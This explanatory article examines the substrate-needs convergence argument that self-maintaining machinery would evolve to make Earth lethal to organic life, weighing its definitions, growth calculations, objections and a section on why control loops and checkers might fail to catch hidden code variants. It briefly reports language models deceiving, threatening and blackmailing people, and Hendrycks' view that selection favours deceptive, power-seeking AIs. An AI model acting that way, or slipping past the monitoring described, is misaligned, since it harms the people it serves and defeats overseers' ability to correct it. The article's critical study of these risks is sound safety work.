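# Substrate-needs convergence: Remmelt Ellen's "The convergent dynamic we missed" and Forrest Landry's argument

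## The 2023 post and Forrest Landry's work behind it

Substrate-needs convergence is an argument in AI safety that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves without people would, over time, make the Earth fit for machines and unfit for organic life. A substrate is the material that makes up a system, such as silicon and metal for a computer or living cells for a person. According to the argument, this would happen because natural selection would act on every part of the machinery, and the parts that lasted would be those whose effects on their surroundings favoured more parts of the same kind. Proponents think the argument holds even for an AI that starts out with the right goals, whereas most arguments that AI could cause extinction begin with an AI that has the wrong ones.

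The reasoning comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and researcher. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Rutt called Landry's output on AI risk "fairly voluminous". Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry a mentor, brought the reasoning to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. At AI Safety Camp, a programme that runs AI safety projects, Ellen coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI development.

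### The texts

Landry's own texts are research notes and a dialogue called *No People as Pets*, whose subtitle describes aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the outside as a "complete failure". Alignment here means that an AI's goals and effects remain acceptable to humans. Roman Yen summarized the dialogue for lay readers in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, with comments from Landry and help from Ellen. Other posts were linking to the summary by January 2024.

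On 2 June 2023 Ellen posted a much longer piece to LessWrong, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* Researchers had by then spent two decades looking for a way to control AGI. Ellen suggested that they might be like the people who kept designing perpetual motion machines, and that someone ought to check. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had put tens of millions of dollars into technical research based on the assumption that a solution exists. Ellen proposed spending a few million on studying whether the problem is unsolvable. The post includes definitions and an outline of the reasoning, but Ellen left out the formal version to keep it brief.

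*The convergent dynamic we missed*, published later in 2023, is an excerpt from that long post. It repeats the passage on convergence almost word for word but omits most of the definitions. In the comments, Ellen had to explain to a critic that a sentence setting the scope of the argument appeared only in the longer text.

The clearest version is by Will Petillo, who hosts welcome meetings for new members of the campaign group PauseAI. Petillo posted *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* on 7 March 2024, drawing on Ellen's long post, *No People as Pets*, a podcast interview with Ellen and a conversation with the researcher Anders Sandberg. Ellen helped edit it to make sure it represented the argument correctly, at least to a first approximation. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true, but reported becoming less sceptical after coming to understand it. The post now opens a sequence,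 *Substrate Needs Convergence*, for readers more used to the standard picture of the alignment problem. Ellen returned to the argument in July 2025 with *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, followed by three shorter posts between August and October.

### What counts as AGI

Ellen defines AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery", and each of the words sets a condition.

- *Self-sufficient*: the parts need no further dealings with humans, or with any creature that shares an ancestor with humans, in order to operate and maintain themselves. Maintenance includes producing replacements.
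- *Learning*: the system adjusts the configuration of its parts for the sake of outcomes that it tracks across several domains.
- *Machinery*: the parts consist of hard artificial material, stable at the temperatures and pressures people live in, and therefore easy to standardise.

Ellen prefers "machinery" to "machine" because the idea of a single agent enclosed in a skin describes humans well but artificial systems poorly. Engineers can swap hardware, copy code exactly and link parts over great distances, so where one agent stops and the next begins is partly a matter of choice.

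Most people usually use "AGI" to refer to how well a system performs at a wide range of tasks, which is not how Ellen defines it. A chatbot in a data centre does not qualify under Ellen's definition, however good its answers, because people make its chips, repair its cooling and keep the power on. In 2023 Ellen placed GPT-4 in "a fuzzy gap" between narrow and general AI. A corporation or an economy that had automated its entire chain of production and operation would qualify, even if no single program ran it.

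Selection needs a population of things that reproduce with variation. The definition of AGI implies such a population, because parts wear out and machinery that maintains itself has to make new ones. The definition also specifies what AGI is made of, so a system that moved over entirely to living cells would no longer count. It sets no condition on goals, so the argument applies even to a perfectly well-meaning AGI.

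It also limits the argument, which implies nothing about an AI whose supply chain people still run. The behaviour of present-day chatbots is weak evidence for or against the argument. Whether anyone would let the last human drop out of the chain is a separate question. Ellen thinks companies are already moving in that direction by replacing workers wherever machines cost less, and gives warehouse and dock workers, market makers and digital artists as examples.

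The other texts use looser terms. Yen defines AGI as any machine that can expand itself and has "self-agency", meaning that there are no limits on the decisions it makes. A commenter named Linda reasonably found this odd, since there seems to be no strong reason to build such an AI. Petillo's post is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that can maintain itself and shape world events, and whose behaviour one can discuss in terms of the theoretical limits of intelligence. In later comments, Petillo treated self-sufficiency as central and kept ASI mainly to meet objections in their strongest form. Petillo thinks the "real trouble" starts once there is "a fully closed loop". Ellen's definition is the most useful because one can check whether people still supply the parts.

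### Two kinds of convergence

Ellen presents substrate-needs convergence as the "hidden complement" of instrumental convergence, the older idea that agents with very different final goals will plan for the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for almost any goal. Ellen's example of instrumental convergence is an AGI that plans to build more computing hardware so that it can simulate the future more accurately. Ellen calls this internal optimisation for explicit goals, meaning that the system represents the aim internally and works towards it.

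Substrate-needs convergence is external selection for implicit needs. Ellen uses chip production to illustrate how different the needs of hardware are from those of bodies. Making chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, at which human tissue burns. Suppose some code in an automated chip plant happens to have side effects that lead to more such plants. More plants produce more chips, which can run more copies of the code. The code spreads because of its effects on its surroundings, which include making them hotter, and nothing in the system has to represent "more furnaces" as a goal.

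A safety researcher who could read an AI's plans, or who had given it exactly the right goals, would have solved much of the problem of instrumental convergence. Neither would help against an effect that the AI doesn't plan and that serves none of its goals.

### Two strengths of claim

In the long post, Ellen calls AGI "safe" if humans would survive it, whether or not it would respect anybody's preferences. *The Control Problem* contains two claims about whether humans would survive AGI, one much stronger than the other.

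*p(T)* is the probability that AGI, once it exists and persists in some form, causes the death of all humans within time *T*.

- *Uncontainability*: no one can establish, by any means, a sound guarantee that *p(T)* stays below some reasonable limit *X* over the long term.
- *Convergence*: *p(T)* approaches 1 as *T* grows, and it is impossible for the trend to be otherwise.

Uncontainability is a claim about what people can know, so it would be true even if the real risk were one in a million, as long as nobody could prove the risk was that low. Convergence is a claim about what will happen, and if it is true, uncontainability follows, because nobody can soundly guarantee that the risk will stay below a limit it will eventually exceed. Uncontainability does not imply convergence, though, and AGI being unpredictable is not in itself a reason to think it lethal.

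Ellen knew of three AI safety researchers who had written about forms of impossibility, and classed all of their arguments under uncontainability. Ellen also considers uncontainability sufficient for policy, because under the precautionary principle nobody should build a technology that might kill everyone and that nobody can show to be safe. That position seems defensible, and it doesn't need a theory of evolving machine parts. Substrate-needs convergence is meant to support the stronger claim.

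In the post, Ellen says "long term" means infinite time in theory and "decades to centuries" in practice. But a probability can approach 1 over infinite time and still be low after centuries. To support the shorter timescale, the argument needs a separate estimate of how fast selection would work.

### Nothing to trade

*No People as Pets* makes an economic argument, which in Yen's summary starts from chemistry. Reactions of silicon compounds generally take place between 500 and 3,000 °C, and those of carbon compounds between about −100 and 500 °C, so machines that make their own parts need different surroundings from cellular life. For both to last on one planet, a barrier has to keep them apart. People could not maintain it against machines with far more energy, so the machines would have to maintain it themselves. They would have to do so forever, without a single lapse, because Landry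 assumes that anything that got through even one pinhole would multiply until it had consumed the organic side.

Landry looks to trade for a reason why they would go to the expense, and holds that every market derives from three: physical labour, intellectual labour and reproduction. He argues that machines do physical work more efficiently than humans, and in conditions that would kill a human worker, and that given enough energy their intelligence outgrows ours. Yen takes reproduction to mean the human sexual market, which is of no interest to a machine. In Ellen's long post, it more naturally reads as producing more machinery. People currently pay the high cost of setting this up, but once the plants exist, the machines can carry on by themselves.

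People have nothing to sell in any of the three markets, so they drop out. The machine economy decouples from the human one, which removes any reason to maintain the barrier or even to keep people as pets.

Being "worse at everything" does not imply having "nothing to trade". Economists have known since David Ricardo that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing every good, because the gains depend on relative costs. But Ricardo's result does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on, or that the stronger one will pay for land it could take. Decoupling still seems a fair guess about self-sufficient machinery that works only to maintain itself.

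In the comments under Yen's summary, Linda objected mainly to that "only". The argument shows that people would be of no use to the machines. Alignment researchers have been trying all along to get an AI to care about people who are of no use to it, so Linda called the argument a rephrasing of the classical alignment problem, but allowed that Landry was at least pointing to an additional risk.

Landry answered in the same thread that alignment depends on metabolism, the way an agent acquires and uses energy and materials. An agent needs energy to act on any goal, takes that energy from its environment, and has to spend some of it on keeping itself going. Two agents' alignment will converge over time to the degree that they share a metabolism, and diverge to the degree that their metabolisms differ. Landry called this "the general theory of alignment convergence". Artificial systems use a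 much wider range of elements and energies than any organism does, so on this theory they must diverge from people down to the level of molecules.

Agents clearly need energy, but whether their aims must eventually follow their energy supply is in dispute, and Landry asserts that they must more than he argues for it in his comment. Yen's own example of chimpanzees also weakens the claim, because humans outcompeted them for resources even though the two species have nearly the same metabolism. Yen mentions chimpanzees to show that a carbon-based AI could still be dangerous, but the example also suggests that shared metabolism isn't what decides whether one species is safe for another.

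Landry then added that no form of control could fully contain the divergence, and the reply to Linda depends on this claim. If designers could give an AI a lasting concern for people, the absence of trade would not matter. The economic argument rules out one external incentive for machines to spare us, but leaves open whether a built-in concern for people could last.

### Petillo's nine steps

Petillo's version has little economics in it and puts the limit on control in the middle. It starts from four things that alignment researchers already need: a reliable way to give an AI goals, goals that its makers would find acceptable, makers who choose on behalf of humanity and not just themselves, and a world that actually uses the safe systems. To these *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* adds a fifth, that a system which starts out safe must stay safe at scale and over the long term. The case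 that it cannot runs as follows:

1. Every system, ASI included, faces fundamental limits on how fully it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment.
2. Machinery that modifies itself, through repair, upgrades or replication, will have effects that even an ASI cannot foresee.
3. Some of those effects will come from new subsystems that act in more growth-oriented ways than the ASI intended.
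4. Selection favours these subsystems over the ones that serve the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this constant pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the goals and subsystems that best meet the subsystems' own needs replace the rest.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems have a competitive advantage over biological life.
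9. An ASI will therefore end up expanding, and will destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its engineers gave it.

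## How selection would reshape the environment

Petillo's argument depends on natural selection working on machine parts much as it does on organisms. Biologists usually give three conditions for selection: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. When all three hold, selection happens without anyone intending it.

### From worn parts to a changed planet

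Self-sufficient machinery has to run mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines to replace its worn parts. So even before selection has any effect, the machinery is changing its surroundings in ways that produce more machinery.

The parts also vary. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, but *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lists other sources of variation that probably matter more. The system learns new code from its inputs, assembles hardware in new configurations, and connects existing parts in new ways. A new connection can produce an effect that neither part had alone.

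Some variants will happen to have side effects that help them persist. In his first interview about AI risk on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry explained this as survivorship. The first cells had no wish to reproduce, but any that could not are no longer here. Rutt then imagined 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, with only a few that tend to expand, and said those few would dominate by 2100. Landry agreed that this was the argument. He thinks the argument would hold even for machines a tenth as intelligent as people.

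People would do much of the selecting at first. Engineers tired of replacing a part that corrodes will design one that lasts longer, for their own convenience. Once people are no longer involved, the machinery goes on replacing parts. The variants that spread bring their side effects with them, and the surroundings shift towards conditions that produce more hardware. Petillo adds that selection is a matter of degree, so the more a part is geared to growth, the greater its advantage.

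Machines differ most from organisms in inheritance, which these texts discuss least. When a chip fails, a factory makes its replacement from the design, so the old chip's peculiarities are lost. Selection can build only on changes that are copied, such as changes to code, chip designs and factory layouts. Ellen's claim that selection acts on "all components" therefore seems too broad. The argument would still work if selection acted only on code, designs and layouts, because code and designs determine what the factories do.

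Nobody has yet observed this in an artificial system. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026), a preprint, cites a 2025 overview by Stepney of virtual artificial life (lifelike systems that exist only in software). Stepney concluded that none yet combines self-maintenance, agency and open-ended adaptation. Self-sufficient machinery would be physical, so this doesn't count directly against the argument, but the argument still lacks a working example.

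### Co-option

Selection on machinery could reuse functions that already exist. Biologists call the reuse of an existing function for a new effect "co-option" or "exaptation". Ellen's example is the hair-like growths on the front legs of small dinosaurs, which turned into feathers for gliding and later for flying. AI systems would have a huge number of functions that selection could reuse, many of them learned from human data.

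Ellen's main analogy is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. After a rat swallows the parasite, the parasite's cells travel to the rat's brain and make proteins that alter regions such as the amygdala, which has a role in fear. The rat stops fearing the smell of cat urine and walks towards it. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. A small change to the rat's navigation is enough to get the parasite there, so it does not need its own system for finding cats.

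The rat is much more capable than *Toxoplasma* but still gets infected, which shows that general capability is not a defence in itself. Ellen adds that the parasite infects about 30% of people and makes them more prone to accidents. The evidence for effects on human behaviour is mixed, but the analogy doesn't depend on them. However, rats don't know about parasites and can't look for them, whereas people discovered *Toxoplasma* and can test for it. The analogy is therefore weak evidence about a system that searches for intruders.

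Ellen thinks the analogy with parasites fails at a different point, and that this difference makes the problem worse. Parasites harm their hosts, so hosts evolve defences against them. A code variant that led to more chip plants would help the rest of the machinery reproduce, so selection would not favour defences against it. Humans would be the parasites in evolutionary terms, because they hold back the machinery's reproduction for their own benefit. Ellen expects selection to remove the limits that people build into the machinery, and compares those limits to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

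Selection removes a burdensome limit only if versions without it arise and outgrow the versions that have it. This is easy to imagine among many rival systems. If a single system ran everything, the variants would have to escape its safeguards from inside, which Petillo compares to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist it and kill the body. Petillo leaves open whether an ASI would do better than an immune system because it is intelligent, or worse because it is larger and more complex. A tumour usually dies with its host, so later tumours rarely inherit its adaptations. Machine variants that help their host would not have this disadvantage, which gives Ellen's argument some support.

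### How fast selection could work

As an illustration, suppose that one program in a million carries a variant that makes it spread 1% better than the others in each generation. A generation lasts 30 days, and nothing corrects the variant. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary programs by 1.01. The number of generations until the two are equally common is

ln(999,999) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390,

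or about 114 years. Halfway through that period the variant still makes up only one program in a thousand, so an observer would have little to notice. Once it reaches half the population, it needs only another 38 years to reach 99%.

The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage, which nobody has measured. With a 10% advantage, the variant would need 12 years to reach half the population, and with a 0.1% advantage it would need more than 1,100. The variant could also die out by chance. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a variant with a 1% advantage that starts as a single copy has only about a 2% chance of becoming established. The calculation also covers only the variant's share of the population, so a variant could take over every machine on Earth while the number of machines stayed the same.

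Landry estimates that selection through self-sufficient machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. Ellen, who reports the estimate, contrasts it with the 3.7 billion years between the origin of life and the start of a mass extinction caused by humans, and gives four reasons for the difference:

- *Pre-assembled functions*: machinery could co-opt AI functions and infrastructure that already exist, whereas the first cells had nothing to build on.
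- *Standardisation*: code can spread between standard machines without anyone having to move or rearrange much matter.
- *Faster reproduction*: factories make hardware in days to months, and humans take decades to reproduce.
- *The terraforming gap*: the Earth is much further from the conditions machinery needs than from those carbon-based life needs, so machinery would change it more.

The estimate comes without a published calculation. The first three reasons suggest that machinery would evolve faster than organisms, though the figure for reproduction applies to chips and servers. A new chip factory takes years to build, and the spread of factories matters more to the environment than the spread of code. The terraforming gap is an odd reason to expect speed, because it describes how much the environment would have to change, and a larger change would normally take longer.

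Landry has given other timescales in interviews on The Jim Rutt Show. In one, he spoke of the gradual handover of power to machines taking two or three human generations. In the follow-up, *Transcript of EP 183*, he expected the harm to show up over about a hundred years and thought it very likely that toxicity would disable all cellular life within a thousand.

He came closest to a calculation when he extrapolated energy use. He argued that if it kept growing at its average rate over the past thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in well under 400 years. This looks overstated. People now use about 20 terawatts. At 2.3% growth a year, which is much faster than the average for the past millennium, energy use rises about tenfold per century, and waste heat would make the Earth's surface as hot as the Sun's after roughly 900 years. The Earth would get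 close to the boiling point of water in about 400 years, which would still be lethal to humans. But the calculation is based on human industry and includes no estimate of selection. Rutt replied that exponential growth stops when it can't continue.

### What machines need

Proponents think the conditions machines need barely overlap with those people need. If machines thrived in the same conditions as people, even fast selection would be harmless. Landry writes that machines are made at 500 to 1,500 °C and then run in places much colder and more sterile than living things prefer. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* adds that machines do better without oxygen, because it causes rust, while carbon-based life needs both oxygen and water.

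The argument is about right on manufacturing temperatures. Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, and the furnaces that grow oxide layers on wafers run at roughly 800 to 1,200 °C. Chip factories also use gases such as arsine, which is dangerous at a few parts per million. But these conditions exist inside sealed equipment. The cleanroom around it has breathable air and is usually kept at 20 to 22 °C and about 45% humidity, and people in protective suits can work there all day. Landry pointed out that manufacturers try to keep people out of cleanrooms, but they do so mainly because people shed particles that ruin chips.

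Chip production also needs oxygen or steam to grow the oxide layers on silicon, and a large factory can use tens of millions of litres of water a day. Conditions in data centres are even closer to those comfortable for people. ASHRAE, an engineering society whose guidelines the industry follows, recommends that air entering servers be between 18 and 27 °C, a comfortable range for an office. Ellen's own definition of machinery requires material that is stable at the temperatures and pressures people live in.

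The needs of machines overlap with ours a good deal while they are running, but much less while factories are making them. The argument needs an explanation of how the lethal conditions inside a furnace would spread everywhere else. Lost heat is wasted energy, so selection for efficient production would favour good insulation, which keeps heat in.

Rutt raised a version of this problem on The Jim Rutt Show, guessing that the world's chip factories would fit into a hundred square miles and its data centres into a thousand, together about 0.002% of the Earth's land. Farming has done far more damage. Landry replied that he did not expect factories to cover the planet, but that their toxic side effects would spread, as plastics, lead and greenhouse gases already have. He said demand for technology would also drive mining and chemical production all over the world, just as demand from cities drives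 farming.

This is a better argument than the one from furnace temperatures because it requires only that machines tolerate a poisoned planet, not that they need one. A world at 60 °C would kill people and most crops, but machines would mainly need more cooling. Petillo makes the related point that people have some hope of restraining industry because they depend on the environment it damages, and machines would lack that dependence. Selection might then favour machinery that dumped its waste over machinery that used energy to clean it up.

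Competition for resources could also kill people, even if machines and humans had the same chemistry. Solar panels that covered all the farmland would starve people at an ordinary temperature. Yen relies on competition when asked about chips made of carbon, answering that machines would still need dry, oxygen-poor surroundings and would still compete with us for atoms. If competition is enough, the argument depends less on the incompatibility of silicon and carbon than the name "substrate-needs convergence" suggests.

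Either route requires the machinery to keep growing until its effects are global. Petillo considers whether growth would stop before it consumed the last pockets of life, because there would be little left to gain, and replies that selection acts on all parts all the time, so sceptics have to explain why any part of the biosphere would be left untouched. That seems to put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Selection does not push every population into every habitat, since some places take more resources to exploit than they provide. The claim that all life would go extinct is also much stronger than the claim that humans would. Microbes live kilometres underground, and nobody has explained why selection would lead machinery to reach them.

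### Objections and Ellen's replies

A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* argued that an AI with an explicit plan should steer the world more effectively than selection could, since engineers already change things much faster than evolution does. Ellen accepted the point about speed but thinks design is less comprehensive, because selection works through every physical interaction between an organism and its surroundings, while a designer works with only the few they have thought of. For example, people invented the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't heal or clean itself the way an eye does.

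Ellen traces the objection to *The Simple Math of Evolution*, a series of posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research. Ellen thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to compare fitness independently of the environment, because a drought that comes once in 200 years can leave only a few previously unfit individuals alive. Ellen also thinks Yudkowsky overlooks information stored in an organism's effects on its surroundings, how fast code spreads, and how closely learning inside an AGI is connected to selection outside it. Finally, Ellen argues that Yudkowsky assumes evolution needs new mutations, when it could co-opt existing code.

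The points about code and co-option are good reasons not to take the pace of biological evolution as a guide. They don't show that selection would beat engineering, because engineers can also copy code quickly and reuse what exists, and the eye's extra features took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The outcome depends on control, meaning whether a designer could notice and remove harmful variants as they arose.

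Mitchell Porter, who debated Ellen under *The Control Problem*, pointed out that machines could also use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Populations do not make decisions, Ellen argued, and any group of machines that skipped the resource-intensive journey would outgrow those that left. This argument works against a population with no central direction, but Porter was asking about a civilisation that might have some. Ellen's reply that no such coordination would be available assumes much of what is in dispute.

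Porter also thought that machines and living things might form a symbiosis, as species have done before. Ellen replies that past partnerships between organisms are no guide here, because organisms and machines would have nothing to exchange. This reply depends on Landry's economic argument being sound.

Porter then asked why people can toilet-train an infant but could not persuade a superintelligent civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen listed many differences. Infants depend on adults, and their ancestors survived partly by listening to them. Children tend to suffer for their own bad behaviour, and the damage stays local. A child also stops growing, while machinery can keep adding parts. Some people never learn, which is not disastrous in a household, but a few groups of machines that stayed on Earth for a few more decades could end human civilisation. Porter accepted that AIs have not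 evolved to behave like children, but said that the purpose of alignment research is to give them similar traits by design.

Porter's other example was the sacred cow. Hindus in India could eat their cattle but have mostly refused to for thousands of years, which looks like lasting self-restraint by a more intelligent species. Ellen replied that 4,000 years is short in human evolution, that cows and people need nearly the same environment and benefit each other, and that some Indians slaughter cows anyway. Calling 4,000 years short is more reasonable than it looks beside an estimate of 500 years, because 4,000 years contain about 160 human generations, while 500 years would contain some 6,000 of the 30-day generations in the illustration above.

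Ellen's strongest reply is that almost all machines would have to restrain themselves, because a single group that stopped doing so could keep growing. But this holds only if the other machines fail to stop that group. Porter concluded that the pressure from substrate needs is real, but that no one has shown it must overcome every opposing pressure. That seems right if we consider only selection.

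An AI that understood the danger might also move to a different substrate, such as biological computers. Ellen answers that a system made entirely of living cells would no longer be artificial, and that a system of standardised parts would still fall under the argument. This makes the conclusion true by definition, but it also implies that an AI could escape the danger by moving to living cells. Ellen's more substantial reply is that living tissue could not hold a copy of the AI or match its general abilities. If so, the AI would lose abilities by moving, though it might accept that loss if it cared enough about people.

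The same commenter suggested that, as a last resort, an aligned AI could upload people, running their minds as software on hardware that could survive the loss of the environment. Ellen replied that brain scans would lose too much biological detail for the results to be human. Philosophers have long disputed whether an upload would be the same person, and selection has no bearing on that question. Either way, uploading would not refute the convergence claim, because the biological humans would still die.

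### Other evolutionary arguments about AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a better-known evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He also starts from variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and expects the process to favour systems that spread at our expense. But in his paper, selection acts mainly on whole AI agents, as companies and militaries adopt whichever agents compete best, and this produces AIs that deceive and seek power. He does not claim that hardware needs would drive the outcome, and he proposes remedies, including better-designed motivations for AIs and institutions that encourage cooperation.

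*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is closer to Landry's economic argument. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people taking part. As AI replaces workers, officials and artists, that dependence weakens, and people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI set out to take it. In both arguments, people gradually stop taking part, but the paper's doesn't depend on selection among machine parts or a conflict between silicon and carbon.

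Evolutionary language also appears in work on present-day chatbots. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) begins with reports of deception, threats and blackmail by language models, and calls AGI an "endogenous evolutionary shock". Ellen's argument would apply even to machinery that had never deceived anyone.

Hendrycks and *Gradual Disempowerment* both describe pressures that people might still resist. A reader could accept everything in both papers and still believe that a well-designed AI would keep people alive indefinitely. To rule that out, Ellen and Landry need the fifth step of Petillo's chain, the claim that no system can have enough control.

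## Why control is said to fall short

The fifth step of Petillo's chain is that an ASI would need more control to preserve its original goals than any system can have. In the comments under Petillo's post, one reader called this step the main crux, and Ellen agreed. Everyone in the debate accepts that control is always incomplete. Ellen asks whether an AGI could have more control than it would need.

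### The control loop

Ellen describes control as a loop of five steps, in which a system

1. detects inputs from its surroundings and its own hardware,
2. models the surroundings from those inputs,
3. simulates how effects will spread through them,
4. compares the effects with reference values, such as conditions people need to survive,
5. acts to correct any effects that depart from those values.

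In a control loop, corrections change the surroundings, sensors pick up the changes, and the loop repeats. Ellen argues that any alignment method has to use such a loop, because even an AI with good values must detect the effects of its actions and correct the ones that go wrong. If so, any general limit on control would also limit alignment.

Ellen thinks every step of control falls short. Sensors register only some effects, and noise hides the faint ones. A model inside the machinery has to be simpler than the world outside it, and it can't include code that the machinery will learn from future inputs. The only way to learn the results of some computations is to run them. Comparing effects requires a common scale for very different kinds of harm. Corrections come late because processing takes time.

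Ellen adds that these gaps multiply. If each of the five steps handled 90% of the relevant effects, one pass through the loop would handle 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But the loop runs many times, and an effect too faint to detect in one pass may be obvious a hundred passes later.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum denied that alignment needs such a loop. Some researchers hope to write down a goal in formal mathematics and build an AI that pursues it. In the commenter's version, a first AI takes a single action, designing a second AI, and does not observe the results. The second AI has enough error correction that its copies would suffer almost no corruption before the end of the universe. Nobody has to steer the first AI towards the right goal, because its makers built it to pursue that goal.

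Ellen replied that the machinery would still have to act in a world too complex to model in advance, and would need feedback to keep its model in line with events. This seems right for the second AI, which is supposed to run the world for a very long time. The first AI can do without a feedback loop only because it hands the long-term work to a successor that has one. A formal goal would still help, because it would give the loop a fixed reference value that engineers could store and copy exactly.

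### The inequality

Ellen's central claim is that there is a "fundamental inequality" between control and selection. Both work through feedback, but control can use only the effects that the system senses, processes and acts on, while selection can use any physical effect that helps a component persist or spread, measured or not. Ellen concludes that control can't cover every effect selection can use, and that critics would need to show that the harmful part of selection is simple enough to model inside the machinery.

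The first part of this argument is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a controller doesn't have to track every cause of a problem. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without detecting whether someone opened a window or the sun came out. An AI protecting people would need to monitor the air, water, temperature and food supply, and could respond to a dangerous change before tracing the code responsible.

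Ellen anticipates part of this objection. The long post concedes that machinery could measure and locally control temperature and pressure, but Ellen considers this misleading because the machinery would need innumerable other conditions. Selection would favour those conditions, and Ellen thinks the machinery's built-in detection and correction could not control them. One of them could involve a slow poison that nobody thought to test for. Detection is also not enough without correction, since people have measured rising carbon dioxide since the 1950s without stopping the rise. Still, an effect would have to become large to kill everyone, which would make it easier to detect.

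Ellen and Landry also think a more intelligent system would be harder to control because it would have more parts. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, and the total number of possible combinations of all sizes grows exponentially. Engineers avoid most of these interactions by dividing systems into modules that interact only through narrow channels, but Ellen expects learning machinery to keep forming connections that its designers never planned.

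Petillo tried to express the dilemma in a formula:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, which is good when *y* is positive. The exponent *a* describes how fast the power of control grows with capability, and *b* describes how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If *b* is larger than *a*, *y* is positive only while *x* is below 1. Petillo suggests that an AI this weak couldn't do what is needed to keep the world safe, such as stopping others from building dangerous AIs.

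The threshold of 1 comes from giving both terms the same weight. Suppose instead that *y* = 1,000*x* − *x*². Control still grows more slowly than the burden on it, but *y* stays positive until *x* reaches 1,000. So even if *b* is larger than *a*, the AI might do everything people want from it well before control fails. Petillo acknowledged that both premises are factual claims about how AI works, and did not know how to prove them. Landry added that control becomes impossible beyond some absolute level of complexity, but he did not estimate that level.

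### Chaos

Petillo gives an intuitive argument for the fifth step, based on simulation. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so physicists can predict the pressure without following any single molecule. But when three stars orbit one another, small errors in their measured positions grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. Petillo asks whether the world an ASI would have to manage is more like the gas or the stars.

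Much of it is probably like the stars, and better intelligence would not remove that limit on long forecasts. But control often works where forecasting fails. A person who can't predict where a broom will be in a minute can still balance it on one hand by correcting each wobble before it grows. Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer. In the 1980s NASA sent the spacecraft ISEE-3 to a comet with the little fuel it had left, because the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun amplified the effect of small manoeuvres.

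Corrections have to arrive faster than errors grow. Ellen argues that they wouldn't, because inspecting new code takes many processor cycles, during which its effects could spread out of reach. The machinery couldn't pause everything during an inspection either, because the inspection runs on the same machinery. This delay is a serious problem for failures that unfold in milliseconds, but it matters much less for selection over the centuries Landry has in mind, as long as someone can still reverse the effects once they become visible.

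### Correction against selection

In the earlier growth example, one program in a million carried a variant that spread 1% better than the others in each 30-day generation. With nothing to correct it, the variant reached half the population in about 114 years. Now suppose that a checking system removes 2% of the variant's copies in each generation. The ratio of variant to ordinary programs then changes each generation by a factor of

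1.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898.

Since this is below 1, the variant shrinks, halving about every five and a half years, even though the checker misses 98% of the copies each month. Removing just under 1% a month would hold the variant steady. If the checker removed only 0.5%, the variant would keep growing, but would take about 230 years to reach half the population.

Ellen answers that correction is itself a form of selection. It removes the variants that can be detected, which leaves more room for the rest. Pesticides and antibiotics favour resistant strains in the same way.

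Suppose, in the same example, that one in every thousand of the original variants has a form that the checker can't see. These hidden variants start as one program in a billion and grow by 1% per generation, while the visible ones shrink. The hidden variants outnumber the visible ones after about 28 years and make up half of all programs after about 171 years. The checker has delayed the takeover by only 57 years.

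But this assumes the checker doesn't improve for 171 years. If engineers found a way to detect the hidden form after 50 years, that form would have grown about 430-fold and would still be in fewer than one program in two million. Removing 2% per generation would then make it shrink as well. Ellen would reply that the improved checker also leaves in place whatever it can't detect, and that the same is true of any method of improving checkers.

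The dispute is therefore about rates. The outcome depends on how often new hidden variants arise, how fast they spread, and how quickly the checker catches up. Nobody in the debate has measured these rates. Selection has more effects to work with, which is a reason to expect more hidden variants but doesn't give a value for any of the rates.

### Fixing bits and fixing behaviour

Digital systems correct some kinds of error extremely well. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the long-term future, used this to argue that space probes could spread across the galaxy as fast as possible while carrying a directive to produce welfare later. The directive might add one part in a billion to the data the probes had to carry anyway. Because computers can compare redundant copies, Shulman expected meaningful mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

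Checksums make such comparisons easy. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and a change to the file will almost always change the number. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random change goes unnoticed is about one in 10⁷⁷. Machines could check one another's files this way and replace any damaged copy, so cosmic rays flipping bits in memory are no great threat to an AI's stored goals.

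Ellen accepts that error correction works for bits but denies that it works for behaviour, and compares the layers of a computer system to show why. Engineers fix flipped bits with redundant copies, and damaged network packets with checksums. They also need virus scanners, because a malicious program can arrive with every bit intact. Even then, a neural network can learn harmful behaviour from data that contains no virus. Errors become harder to define at each layer, and success at one layer gives no protection at the next. A checksum can show that a program is unchanged, but it can't show whether a new program is an improvement.

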